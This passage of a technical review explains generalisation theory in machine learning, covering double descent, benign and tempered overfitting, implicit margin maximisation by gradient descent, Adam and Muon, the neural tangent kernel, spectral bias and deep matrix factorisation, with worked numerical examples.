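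The terms with σ² are the variance, the error that comes from fitting noise. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. The term with r² is the bias, here meaning the part of the true rule that the fit misses. The learned weights are a combination of n inputs in a space of p dimensions, so on average they capture only a fraction n/p of the squared norm of the true weights. For 200 examples, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

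| Weights | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 180 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 220 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 5. The second descent is real, but in this setting it is no argument for large models. The lowest error is on the classical side, and with 2,000 weights the model does barely better than predicting zero. (The true rule uses every coordinate in each row, so the rows are different problems with equally strong signals.)

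Large models do perform best under other assumptions. If a few hidden factors determine the label and each coordinate is a noisy measurement of those factors, each added coordinate gives more information about the factors. For natural choices of the settings, Hastie and colleagues found that test error here keeps falling beyond the peak and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many weights per example.

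### Measurements on neural networks

Belkin and colleagues found the same curve on real data. They first used networks with a fixed random first layer, for which training the last layer is linear regression. With 10,000 MNIST digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Far beyond the peak, it was more accurate than the best small model. The norm of the weights was also highest at the peak and fell afterwards. In a smaller demonstration with ten data points, the norm (rescaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

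They then trained both layers of networks of different sizes on 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. The peak came at ten weights per image because the squared loss required the network to match ten outputs for each image. They started each network below the peak from the weights of the next smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. This could have distorted the curve, but the double descent was still visible without reusing weights, though the measurements were noisier.

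The ratio of weights to outputs doesn't locate the peak in general, so Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, replaced it with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They expected unusual behaviour where this number is close to the size of the training set. In convolutional networks, ResNets (deep convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and transformers, the peak appeared near the point where the model first fitted its data. Adding label noise, augmenting the images or enlarging the training set moved the peak towards larger models.

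Two predictions follow, and Nakkiran and colleagues confirmed both. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so a large network's test error can fall, rise to the peak and fall again during training. More training data moves the peak towards larger models, so it can raise the test error of a model that was previously past the peak. Some translation models had higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000.

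VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot predict where these peaks occur, because label noise and longer training move the peak without changing either measure.

Label noise made double descent much stronger. Without added noise, ResNets showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10, but ResNets on CIFAR-100 and transformers on translation still showed a peak. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that a ResNet of standard width showed strong double descent during training only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were random. Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that noise is a stand-in for any mismatch between the model and the data. Linear models support this, since they can have a peak without noise if they cannot represent the true rule.

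### When regularisation removes the peak

The peak depends on both the model and the training procedure, and a different procedure can remove it. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared norm of the weights, to the squared error. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that for independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the best λ is pσ²/r², whatever the number of examples, and that with this λ more data never raises the expected test error. It also proved a similar result for larger models. In the table above, the best penalty would lower the error from 9 to about 1.6 at 180 weights, and from 10.45 to about 2.0 at 220 weights.

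The result depends on the data distribution. The same paper describes a two-dimensional problem with a rare and very noisy type of input, where two training examples give a slightly higher error than one, even with the best penalty. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, tuned weight decay removed most of the peak, but the best amount varied with network size.

Early stopping also usually removes the peak, because training ends before the network fits the noise. The one exception in the earlier *Deep Double Descent* experiments was ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without added noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such regularisation may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no peak. Many large language models also train on too much text to interpolate it.

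*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) compares two ways of using the same convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. Networks trained individually with stochastic gradient descent had the usual peak in test loss. There was no pronounced peak when the predictions of many networks were averaged, with the networks sampled approximately from a Bayesian posterior that favours weights that fit the data and, through a Gaussian prior, small weights. With entirely random labels, the individual networks near the peak had a mean test loss of 8.66, while the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.30, the same as assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

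The posterior in this comparison both averages networks and restrains their weights, and averaging alone achieved less. With 20% label noise, averaging at least 32 ordinary networks removed the rise in classification error between two widths near the peak, but with random labels the loss still rose between two such widths after averaging 16 networks. Restraining the weights therefore probably matters, as it does in ridge regression.

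### Benign overfitting

Noise becomes less harmful beyond the peak, but in the table this came at the cost of losing most of the signal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the true rule. They called this benign overfitting. The answer depends mainly on the covariance of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along its perpendicular principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions remain after the first k:

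r_k = (Σ λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ λᵢ for i > k)² / (Σ λᵢ² for i > k).

If the m remaining directions have equal variance, both ranks equal m. If the variances are unequal, the ranks are smaller, because the largest few dominate. For example, the infinite sequence of variances 1, ½, ¼, … has r₀ = 2 and R₀ = 3.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. This divides the directions into k* important ones and a long tail. If k* is small enough compared with n, the expected error from fitting noise is, up to constant factors,

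σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the tail directions. For overfitting to be benign as n grows, k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n must all approach zero. The last condition keeps the total variance small enough to preserve the signal.

A dataset of 1,000 examples might have ten important directions of variance 1 and a million tail directions of variance 0.00001. The tail parts of any two inputs are then almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 10. The model can fit an error e in one label by adding e/10 times the tail part of that example's input to its weights. This changes the prediction for that input by about e and hardly affects predictions for the other training inputs. On a new input, it typically changes the prediction by only about 0.001e.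 The 1,000 such changes have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a squared error of about 0.001σ², which equals σ² · n/R_{k*}. The ten important directions add about 0.01σ².

Spreading the noise works because no single tail direction matters much for prediction. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) explains the role of the effective rank in the same way. When the effective rank is large, the small variances are roughly equal, so the error from fitting noise can be divided evenly among many directions. The analysis calculates the error of one particular solution and does not rely on uniform convergence, which can fail to explain good predictions even in linear problems.

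### What the data must be like

Small changes to the example make the same algorithm fail. With 1,000 tail directions instead of a million, n/R_{k*} would be about 1, and the noise would no longer be spread thinly. If instead the million tail directions each had variance 0.001, the tail part of each input would have a squared length of about 1,000. The model would fit about half of the signal using the tail, which doesn't help predict new inputs, and its weights in the important directions would be only about half their true size.

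Gradient descent picks the smallest-norm solution whatever the target. This helps when the target depends mainly on directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the label depended instead on one of the million tail directions, the smallest-norm solution would recover only about 0.1% of the relevant weight.

The range of suitable covariances can be narrow. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, with variances proportional to k^(−α) · ln(k + 1)^(−β), Bartlett and colleagues found that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than the number of examples. They suggest that something similar might matter in deep networks, but their theorem doesn't apply even to lazy training, because the features there violate its independence assumption.

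Later work extends the theory to related models. *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) uses the same effective ranks for networks with several layers but no nonlinear functions. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) applies the condition to ridge regression used for two-class classification, and its results suggest that a few large variances followed by a long tail are necessary there too.

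### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Real networks usually pay a lasting price for fitting noise. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classified learning methods by what happens to their test error as the number of examples grows without limit:

| Type | Test error with unlimited data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Falls to the lowest possible level | Certain local averages that give nearby points unlimited weight |
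| Tempered | Settles between the lowest possible level and guessing | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Reaches the level of guessing or, in regression, grows without limit | Regression at the double-descent peak |

The nearest-neighbour method is an example of tempered overfitting. If 10% of the training labels in a two-class problem are wrong, a classifier that copies the nearest label will be wrong about 10% of the time when judged against the correct labels, however many training examples it has. More data brings the neighbours closer but doesn't make their labels more reliable.

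For kernel regression, the type depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decrease. These eigenvalues play the role of the variances λᵢ. If they fall like k^(−α) with α greater than 1, the extra error approaches (α − 1)σ². Laplace kernels and the kernels that describe very wide ReLU networks behave this way, so they are tempered, and their extra error shrinks roughly as 1/d as the input dimension d grows. The eigenvalues of Gaussian kernels fall much faster, which makes these kernels catastrophic in the limit. This is compatible with earlier experiments in which Gaussian kernels did well on noisy data, because those experiments used limited numbers of examples.

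Mallinar and colleagues tested a large ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the images grouped into animals and vehicles. They flipped a fraction of the training labels and trained the network until it fitted them all. Flipping more labels led to more test errors, and the extra errors remained as the training set grew, which is the tempered pattern. When they stopped training early, the pattern was benign.

Their conclusion doesn't contradict the theorem about linear regression, because the two use different limits. Benign overfitting typically requires many more dimensions than examples. If the distribution stays fixed while data accumulate, as in most applications, there are eventually too few spare directions for the number of examples. In the example with a million tail directions, the noise would become harmful again as the number of examples approached a million.

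Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) looked for a similar separation of signal and noise in nonlinear networks. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, they trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest network learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 passes through the data. From then until about 7,000 passes, it fitted the wrong labels and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell again. In the layers near the output, the network's responses to correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class became increasingly different, and its responses to test images that it classified correctly resembled those to correctly labelled training images.

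Kubo and colleagues describe the final state as benign overfitting, but a result for one training set size cannot distinguish benign from tempered overfitting. The separation is also not enough to explain the second descent, because the medium-sized network fitted both kinds of label about equally well and separated them to a similar degree, yet its test loss did not fall a second time.

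## Classification: gradient descent favours large margins

In linear regression, gradient descent converges to an exact fit. Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy, and no finite weights minimise these losses when the classifier can fit the data perfectly. A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score w·x and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. If the true label is y, the signed score u = y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−u)), which is positive for every u and falls towards zero as u grows.

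Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w* gives every training example a positive signed score. Moving from any w in the direction of w* raises every signed score and so lowers the loss. The slope is therefore never zero, and no finite w minimises the loss. The loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit. Since doubling the weights changes no prediction, the classifier's eventual predictions depend on the direction in which the weights grow.

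### The maximum-margin direction

The margin of w is its smallest signed score on the training set divided by ‖w‖. This ratio is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Let ŵ be the shortest weight vector that gives every example a signed score of at least 1. It points in the direction with the largest margin, which is 1/‖ŵ‖.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to this direction from any starting point, if the steps are small enough. The argument is simplest for the exponential loss, e^(−u), which the logistic loss resembles when u is large:

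1. Each step adds to the weights a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label and by e^(−u).
2. As the weights grow, the signed scores move apart. An example with a score of 20 contributes e^(−10) times as much as one with a score of 10, so eventually only the examples with the smallest score matter. These are the support vectors.
3. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of the terms yᵢxᵢ for the support vectors, with coefficients αᵢ that are not negative. Scale it so that the support vectors have a signed score of exactly 1, and call the result ŵ.
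4. If another vector w′ also gives every example a score of at least 1, then w′·ŵ ≥ Σ αᵢ = ŵ·ŵ. So w′ cannot be shorter than ŵ, and ŵ has the largest margin.

The same reasoning shows how fast the weights grow. If they are ŵ ln t after t steps, each support vector has a score of ln t and contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−ln t) = 1/t. Adding up steps proportional to 1/t gives growth like ln t, as assumed.

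This sketch assumes that the direction converges. The full proof establishes this and shows that the weights equal ŵ ln t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost every dataset. After division by the norm, the remainder shrinks like 1/ln t, so the margin approaches its limit at that rate, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t. The starting point affects only the remainder, so its influence fades, unlike in regression. However, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that losses whose tails fall too slowly as u grows need not lead to the maximum margin.

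### How slow the convergence is

Suppose the two training examples are (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, −2) with label −1. Their signed scores are w₁ and 2w₂, so ŵ = (1, ½) and the maximum margin is 0.894. If gradient descent starts at zero and minimises the exponential loss with very small steps, the weights are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t), where t is the number of steps times the step size.

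| t | Training loss | Weights | Margin | Angle from ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | (2.4, 1.9) | 0.791 | 11.2° |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | (6.9, 4.1) | 0.857 | 4.4° |
| 10⁶ | 0.0000012 | (13.8, 7.6) | 0.876 | 2.3° |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | (27.6, 14.5) | 0.885 | 1.1° |

Halving the remaining angle requires squaring the training time, so no real run reaches the limit. But the margin is already 88% of its maximum at t = 10.

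Bao (2026) studied this early phase in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*. In simulations, the direction of the weight vector settled long before its norm stopped growing noticeably. The theorem is much weaker than this: for inputs of length at most 1 and a maximum margin of γ, it typically guarantees early alignment only up to a cosine of about √γ. For γ = 0.01, the cosine is 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of 84°.

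Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out validation images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory for linear models predicts that validation loss can rise while error falls, because growing weights increase the loss on every image the classifier still gets wrong. A rising validation loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training if the goal is low classification error.

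Nacson and colleagues proved that for linear models with the exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks speeds up convergence to the maximum margin, improving the rate from 1/ln t to ln t/√t.

### Networks and KKT points

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights θ by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For these networks, the margin is the smallest signed score divided by ‖θ‖^L.

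Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. From then on, with infinitesimally small steps, the quantity ln(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L never decreases. It differs from the margin by at most ln n/‖θ‖^L for n examples, which vanishes as the weights grow. The norm of the weights grows like (ln t)^(1/L), even more slowly than in linear models. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained at a constant step size had a margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When the step size was raised as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, with the loss by then below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

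A rising margin need not reach the maximum. Lyu and Li proved that the direction of the weights approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of finding the shortest weights that keep every signed score at least 1. At a KKT point, all the scores meet this constraint, and the weight vector is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the scores that equal exactly 1. To first order, no small change can then shorten the weights without violating the constraint. This proves that the margin is the largest possible for a linear model, as in step 4 above, but not for a network, much as a zero slope can mark a saddle instead of a minimum.

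In one case, a network has two hidden ReLU units, A and B, and is trained on two inputs, (4, 1) and (−4, 1), both labelled +1. Unit A starts with incoming weights along (0, 1) and a positive output weight. Unit B starts with incoming weights along (0, −1), so it outputs zero on both inputs, has no gradient and never changes. Unit A must fit both inputs alone, and as it grows, B becomes negligible relative to A. The margin approaches 0.5, whereas using one unit for each input would give 1.03. The limit is not a local maximum either, because giving B small weights along (1, 0) and a small positive output weight, then readjusting A, would increase the margin.

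Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, proved that for some datasets such failures occur with positive probability when the starting weights are random. They also proved that fully connected linear networks always reach the maximum margin. In two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is at least a local maximum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input on every training example. In convolutional networks, which share weights, this condition does not guarantee even a local maximum.

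### Infinitely wide networks

Unit B was a problem because no other unit could replace it. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) shows that training both layers of a network with infinitely many hidden units leads to a true maximum margin, measured in the variation norm of the function.

This norm comes from the way ReLU units can be rescaled. Doubling a unit's incoming weights a and halving its output weight b leaves its function unchanged. Across all rescalings that preserve the function, the smallest value of ½(‖a‖² + b²) is |b|·‖a‖. A network with small weights therefore has a small sum of |b|·‖a‖ over its units. The variation norm of a function is the smallest such sum among networks that represent it.

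Training only the output layer gives a kernel norm instead, which depends on the squares of the output weights. Suppose there are K fixed units with incoming weights of length 1, none of them a combination of the others, and the output weights are c₁, …, c_K. The variation norm over these units is Σ|cₖ|, and the kernel norm, scaled for the number of units, is √(K Σ cₖ²). If every cₖ is 1/K, both norms are 1. If one output weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the variation norm is still 1 but the kernel norm is √K. Training both layers therefore favours functions that rely on a few well-chosen units. When the labels depend on a few hidden directions in the input, Chizat and Bach obtained generalisation bounds that do not grow with the input dimension. They did not bound the training time needed to reach such a solution.

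### The optimiser sets the norm

Gradient descent favours a large Euclidean margin because each step is in the direction that reduces the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Other optimisers use different measures of length. Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size, so all the weights move by roughly equal amounts. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions) to approximately 1. Spectral descent sets them to exactly 1.

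| Optimiser | Norm of the margin it favours |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean |
| Sign descent; Adam without its stability constant | Largest absolute weight (max norm) |
| Spectral descent; idealised Muon | Largest singular value (spectral norm) |
| Adam or Muon with a fixed stability constant | Euclidean, once gradients are tiny |

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved the max-norm result for linear classifiers with two classes. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended it to many classes and added the spectral case. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended both results to networks with smooth activations, but showed only that the limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin-maximisation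 problem. It also assumed that the direction converges and the step size decays. Gronich and Vardi then trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as odd or even. Muon reached the largest spectral margin, normalised gradient descent the largest Euclidean margin, and Adam and a sign-based method the largest max-norm margins.

The table's last row concerns a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Adam first moved towards the max-norm margin, then turned towards the Euclidean one when its gradients fell to about the size of this constant. They argue that with the usual value of 10⁻⁸, real training ends before that happens.

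Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved the corresponding result for Muon in linear classification. Muon divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the scaled gradient is close to zero, where the polynomial is almost linear. The update is then nearly proportional to the gradient, so Muon behaves like gradient descent.

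Their example has a single training input, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent from zero gives the two diagonal weights a ratio of 2, while exact spectral descent gives a ratio of 1. Muon with five iterations and no stability constant gives a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, so it maximises neither margin.

Batch size matters too. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin if it uses one example per step. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) proves a margin guarantee for steepest descent without momentum, but only for large batches. If the margin is a tenth of the paper's bound on the size of the inputs, the guarantee requires each batch to contain about 98% of the data.

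### When a different norm helps

A larger margin in some norm does not guarantee a lower test error. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, compared gradient descent with spectral descent on synthetic matrices. Each input combined a signal shared by its class with a "shortcut", a pattern unique to that example and useless for predicting the labels of others. Some training labels were wrong, and a classifier could fit those labels only by using the shortcuts.

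In one experiment with 100 examples, each label had a 45% chance of being wrong, and both gradient descent and spectral descent fitted all the labels after one step. When the shortcuts shared a direction, spectral descent predicted new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent stayed close to chance. Gradient descent did much better when the shortcuts pointed in many different directions.

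This happens because spectral descent gives every direction in an update equal strength. Shortcuts that share a direction split that strength between them, which limits how far memorisation can outweigh the signal. If 100 shortcuts have 100 different directions, each gets the full strength. Braun and colleagues also proved that a single spectral step can fit the wrong labels and still generalise well, whereas further training, which approaches the maximum margin, can make the test error substantially worse.

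These are linear models with artificial data. Gronich and Vardi leave open the question of when choosing an optimiser for its margin would improve the generalisation of real networks.

### From a margin to a guarantee

The hope that implicit bias could rescue classical theory rests on a short calculation. It starts with a linear classifier that separates m training examples with margin γ, where every input has norm at most r. Rescaling the weights so that the smallest signed score is 1 makes their norm 1/γ. The calculation then replaces the count of errors with a ramp loss, which is 1 for negative signed scores, falls linearly to 0 as the score rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 above that. The ramp loss is never below the true error, and its average on the training set is zero.

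With a norm limit of 1/γ, the earlier formula for linear functions puts their Rademacher complexity at no more than r/(γ√m). Applying the ramp cannot increase this, because its slope is never steeper than 1. The Rademacher bound for such losses then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ 2r/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/2m).

With 50,000 examples, inputs of length 1 and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 limits the test error to about 0.095, even with a million weights. A margin of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.90, which is uninformative for two classes.

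Strictly, the bound requires choosing the limit on the norm before seeing the data. To get around this, one can apply the bound to the limits 1, 2, 4 and so on at once, giving each a share of δ. This at most doubles the first term (if the norm is at least 1) and slightly increases the second.

This bound depends on the labels through the margin, unlike the bounds that random labels rule out. For example, if all the inputs have length r and are perpendicular to one another, the largest margin for any labelling is r/√m. The first term is then 2, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee for random labels.

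Gradient descent moves towards the largest margin, which gives the smallest bound. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) presents this as a way to explain generalisation in logistic regression. Convergence is slow, but the bound can use whatever margin training has reached. Gradient descent can find a large margin only if the data allow one, though, and wrong labels often leave only a small one. In such cases, analysing the maximum-margin classifier directly can give a tighter bound. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) does this for data drawn from two clusters, and its result also applies to logistic regression trained by gradient descent.

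For deep networks, the corresponding bounds typically contain the product of all the layers' norms divided by the smallest signed score. Convergence to a KKT point puts no useful limit on that ratio, so it has to be measured in each trained network.

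## Which parts of a function are learned first

The smallest norm and the largest margin describe where training ends, but implicit bias also appears in the order in which a network fits the parts of its target. For very wide networks, one can calculate this order exactly, and the numbers that set it also determine the final fit. In networks whose features change during training, the order can determine which of the solutions that fit the data exactly training reaches, even when that solution has a very large norm.

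### The neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent corrects a network's output on one input, its outputs on other inputs change too. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined a measure of similarity that gives the size of this side effect. Let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to every weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

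Suppose training minimises half the mean squared error on n examples, and the current error on xᵢ is eᵢ. A step of size η changes the weights by −(η/n) Σ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). To first order, the output on any input x then changes by −(η/n) Σ K(x, xᵢ) eᵢ.

K normally changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and suitably scaled weights, K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, K depends only on the network's depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. This is lazy training, with ∇f(x) as the fixed features.

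A kernel that stays constant during training has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of error that training shrinks without changing their shape. After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ has shrunk to e^(−λt) times its initial size. On the training set, the eigenvalues are those of the matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n.

Take two similar training inputs, with K = 1.01 between each input and itself and K = 0.99 between the two. If their errors are equal, λ = (1.01 + 0.99)/2 = 1. If the errors are equal and opposite, λ = (1.01 − 0.99)/2 = 0.01. Suppose the labels are 3 and 1 and both outputs start at zero. The network quickly learns the average label, 2, and is slow to learn that one label lies above the average and the other below it:

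| t | Error left, λ = 1 | Error left, λ = 0.01 | Outputs (labels 3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 95% | 2.04 and 1.94 |
| 50 | 0% | 61% | 2.39 and 1.61 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.7% | 2.99 and 1.01 |

Real data can produce similar differences in speed. For 512 MNIST digits and a network 10,000 units wide, Jacot and colleagues measured the kernel's three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first belongs to an almost constant function, and the error along it halves by t = 15, while the error along the second eigenfunction takes until t = 640 to halve. They also trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting output only along the second eigenfunction. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. In a separate test, the kernel of a network 500 units wide grew noticeably within 200 steps.

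Long enough training removes the training error along every eigenfunction with a positive eigenvalue, so the order of learning alone does not explain good predictions on new inputs. But the eigenvalues also determine the final fit, which is the exact fit with the smallest kernel norm, apart from a contribution from the random starting function. A component of size c along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ adds c²/λ to the squared norm, so the slow component in the example adds 100 times as much as a fast one of the same size. A wide network therefore needs more examples to learn a target made of slow components than one made of fast components.

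### Low frequencies first

Because K is large for similar inputs, a wide network should first learn functions that change slowly as the input changes. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Wide networks learn spherical harmonics of low degree, the sphere's equivalent of low-frequency waves, more easily than those of high degree, a tendency called *spectral bias*. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extended the theory from the training inputs to new ones, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks in the kernel regime.

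Networks of ordinary width also show this preference. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so the order did not simply follow how much each wave contributed to the loss.

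They then added wave-like noise to the labels of MNIST digits. Low-frequency noise worsened the network's best validation loss during training. High-frequency noise hardly affected it, because the network fitted the true labels before it began to fit the noise. This may explain why early stopping protects against noisy labels, and why it would fail against errors that vary smoothly with the input.

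A lower-frequency function does not necessarily generalise better. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that raised test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a more complicated curve or surface, because a function that varies slowly across the whole space can still vary quickly along a tightly folded curve.

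### Networks first learn what a simpler model would

Frequency is hard to measure for images, so Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks with simpler classifiers instead. They measured how much information a network's predictions F give about the true labels Y, and how much of it remains once the predictions L of a simple classifier are known. The difference,

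I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

is the part of the network's performance that the simple classifier explains.

In one task, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had become as informative as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80% of its performance. An equally informative artificial classifier with random mistakes explained only 31%. For this task they chose the linear classifier that best matched the network, which favours a high figure, but there was no guarantee that any linear classifier would match so well.

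The network later learned things that no linear classifier could, while keeping what it had learned first. The linear classifier still explained about as much of the network's performance after the network had fitted every training example. A comparison of an 18-layer ResNet with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers showed a similar sequence, though the stages overlapped more. The six-layer network explained 72% of the ResNet's performance, compared with 40% for an equally accurate random classifier.

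On a sphere, linear functions are the harmonics of degree one, so under the kernel theory they would also be learned early. But the theory does not cover these networks, and Nakkiran and colleagues left open both why linear learning comes first and which measure of complexity increases during training. Candidates include frequency and sensitivity to the input, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the notions of simplicity in this literature as not equivalent to one another.

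### Matrix factorisation

With a constant kernel, the network fits each component at its own fixed rate. When features change, the rates change too, and matrix completion is the standard problem for studying this. The learner sees some entries of a matrix, such as people's ratings of films, and has to predict the rest. Many matrices fit the observed entries exactly. A low-rank matrix, which is a sum of a few products of one column and one row, is often a good guess because it corresponds to a few shared tastes.

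A deep linear network writes the matrix as a product of N factors, W = W_N ⋯ W₁, and trains the factors by gradient descent. If the factors are full-sized, the product can have any rank. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how each singular value σ of W grows:

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g, where g = −⟨∇ℓ(W), uvᵀ⟩.

Here ℓ is the loss, u and v are the singular vectors for σ, and g is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ increased. The equation assumes infinitesimally small steps and factors of matching size at the start. The second assumption is approximately true when all the starting weights are tiny.

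With one factor, the growth rate is just g. With two, it is proportional to σ, so a small singular value grows slowly at first and then exponentially. With three, it is proportional to σ^(4/3), which delays small singular values even more. Suppose two singular values start at the same size, with g held at 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. By the time the first reaches 1, the second has reached:

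| Number of factors | Both start at 0.001 | Both start at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0000078 |

A twofold difference in g becomes a 31-fold difference with two factors and a 166-fold difference with three, and smaller starting weights widen it further. In real training g is not constant, because it falls to zero for the leading singular value once that value has fitted its share of the data. The next singular value then grows. If the first few can fit all the observed entries, the loss reaches zero before the others have grown, so the order of learning selects an exact fit that is close to low rank.

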